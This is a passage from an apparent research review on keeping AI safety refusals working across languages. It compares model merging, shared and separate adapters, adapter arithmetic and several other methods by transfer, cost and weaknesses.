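- *Model Merging* (2026) reports that a merge of Italian, English, German and Dutch models beat every one of them on a science exam. Dutch rose from 50% to 69%.
- In *Merge and Conquer* (2026), models merged from several languages were more balanced than those merged for one, but usually weaker in the target language.
- *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) found that merging separately tuned translation models lost most of what tuning had gained. One model tuned on all the languages did about as well as the separate ones, so the model had enough capacity and the merging itself was at fault.

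The failure in translation may not apply to refusals. The translation models had to learn to write different languages, so their weight changes were likely to conflict, while a harmful request should lead to a refusal in any language. However, Dmonte and colleagues give a reason to expect merging to work less well for refusals. They merged adapters for English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese in Llama 3.1 (8B). The merged model matched joint training on summaries and reasoning, but it scored 0.724 on judging whether a text was positive or negative, compared with 0.750 for joint training, and most of the loss was in English. They suspect that merging works less well for tasks with only a few possible answers, and deciding whether to refuse is such a task. Neither explanation has direct support from safety tests.

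The clearest benefit of merging is cheaper maintenance. When Dmonte and colleagues added English data, they retrained only the English adapter and merged again. This took 1.0 hour and $31.50, compared with 3.8 hours and $119.70 for retraining on all the data. In a company's own application, the saving was 62%. The first round of training cost almost the same either way. A team that often adds safety examples in one language would save a lot, but it would have to test every language again after each merge.

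Merging can also protect existing safety when a developer adds a new language. *BYOL* (2026) describes models trained on Chichewa and Māori and then merged with the original Gemma 3. The merged models scored close to Gemma on bias and toxicity, while the unmerged ones scored worst. All of these tests were in English, so they do not show whether the models would refuse a harmful request in Chichewa.

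If all the training data exist already, arithmetic can even produce an adapter for a language without safety data. Dmonte and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues that does this for other tasks. Applied to safety, it would be:

Swahili safety adapter ≈ English safety adapter + (Swahili adapter − English adapter for some other task)

The difference in brackets is the gap between the languages. The formula assumes this gap is the same for every task, which is doubtful for a model that can answer ordinary Swahili questions but does not refuse harmful ones.

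For the team with 3,000 examples, one shared adapter is the sensible starting point because it keeps the most transfer between languages and works for every request. If arithmetic or other skills suffer, the team can add a mask. If one language gets worse while the others improve, the team can first change the data proportions, then try a separate adapter for that language. Merging becomes attractive once the team has to update different languages at different times.

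| Option | Transfer kept | Interference avoided | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared adapter | Most, including to languages without data | None by design | One training run, repeated for each update | Can damage other skills |
| Separate adapters | None between languages' safety data | All between languages' safety data | One small run per language | Needs language detection and leaves other languages uncovered |
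| Soteria, one edit per language | Little by design | Some, since the chosen heads probably overlap | A harmful copy and a search for heads in each language | Smallest gains in low-resource languages |
| Shared adapter with a mask | Much, including to languages not used to choose neurons | Protects other skills, not languages from each other | One run and a search for neurons | Slightly less safe than a standard adapter |
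| Sparse weight editing | From English to other languages | Limited, as Hebrew showed | Translated requests, but no answers or training | Leaves many unsafe answers in Bengali |
| Layer swapping | From English to the target language | Repairs some harm from language training | One safety copy, reused for each language | Did not help Swahili in Qwen3 |
| Merging single-language models | Some, depending on the method | During training, but conflicts can return in the merge | Updates cost 62% to 74% less | Uneven results and few safety tests |
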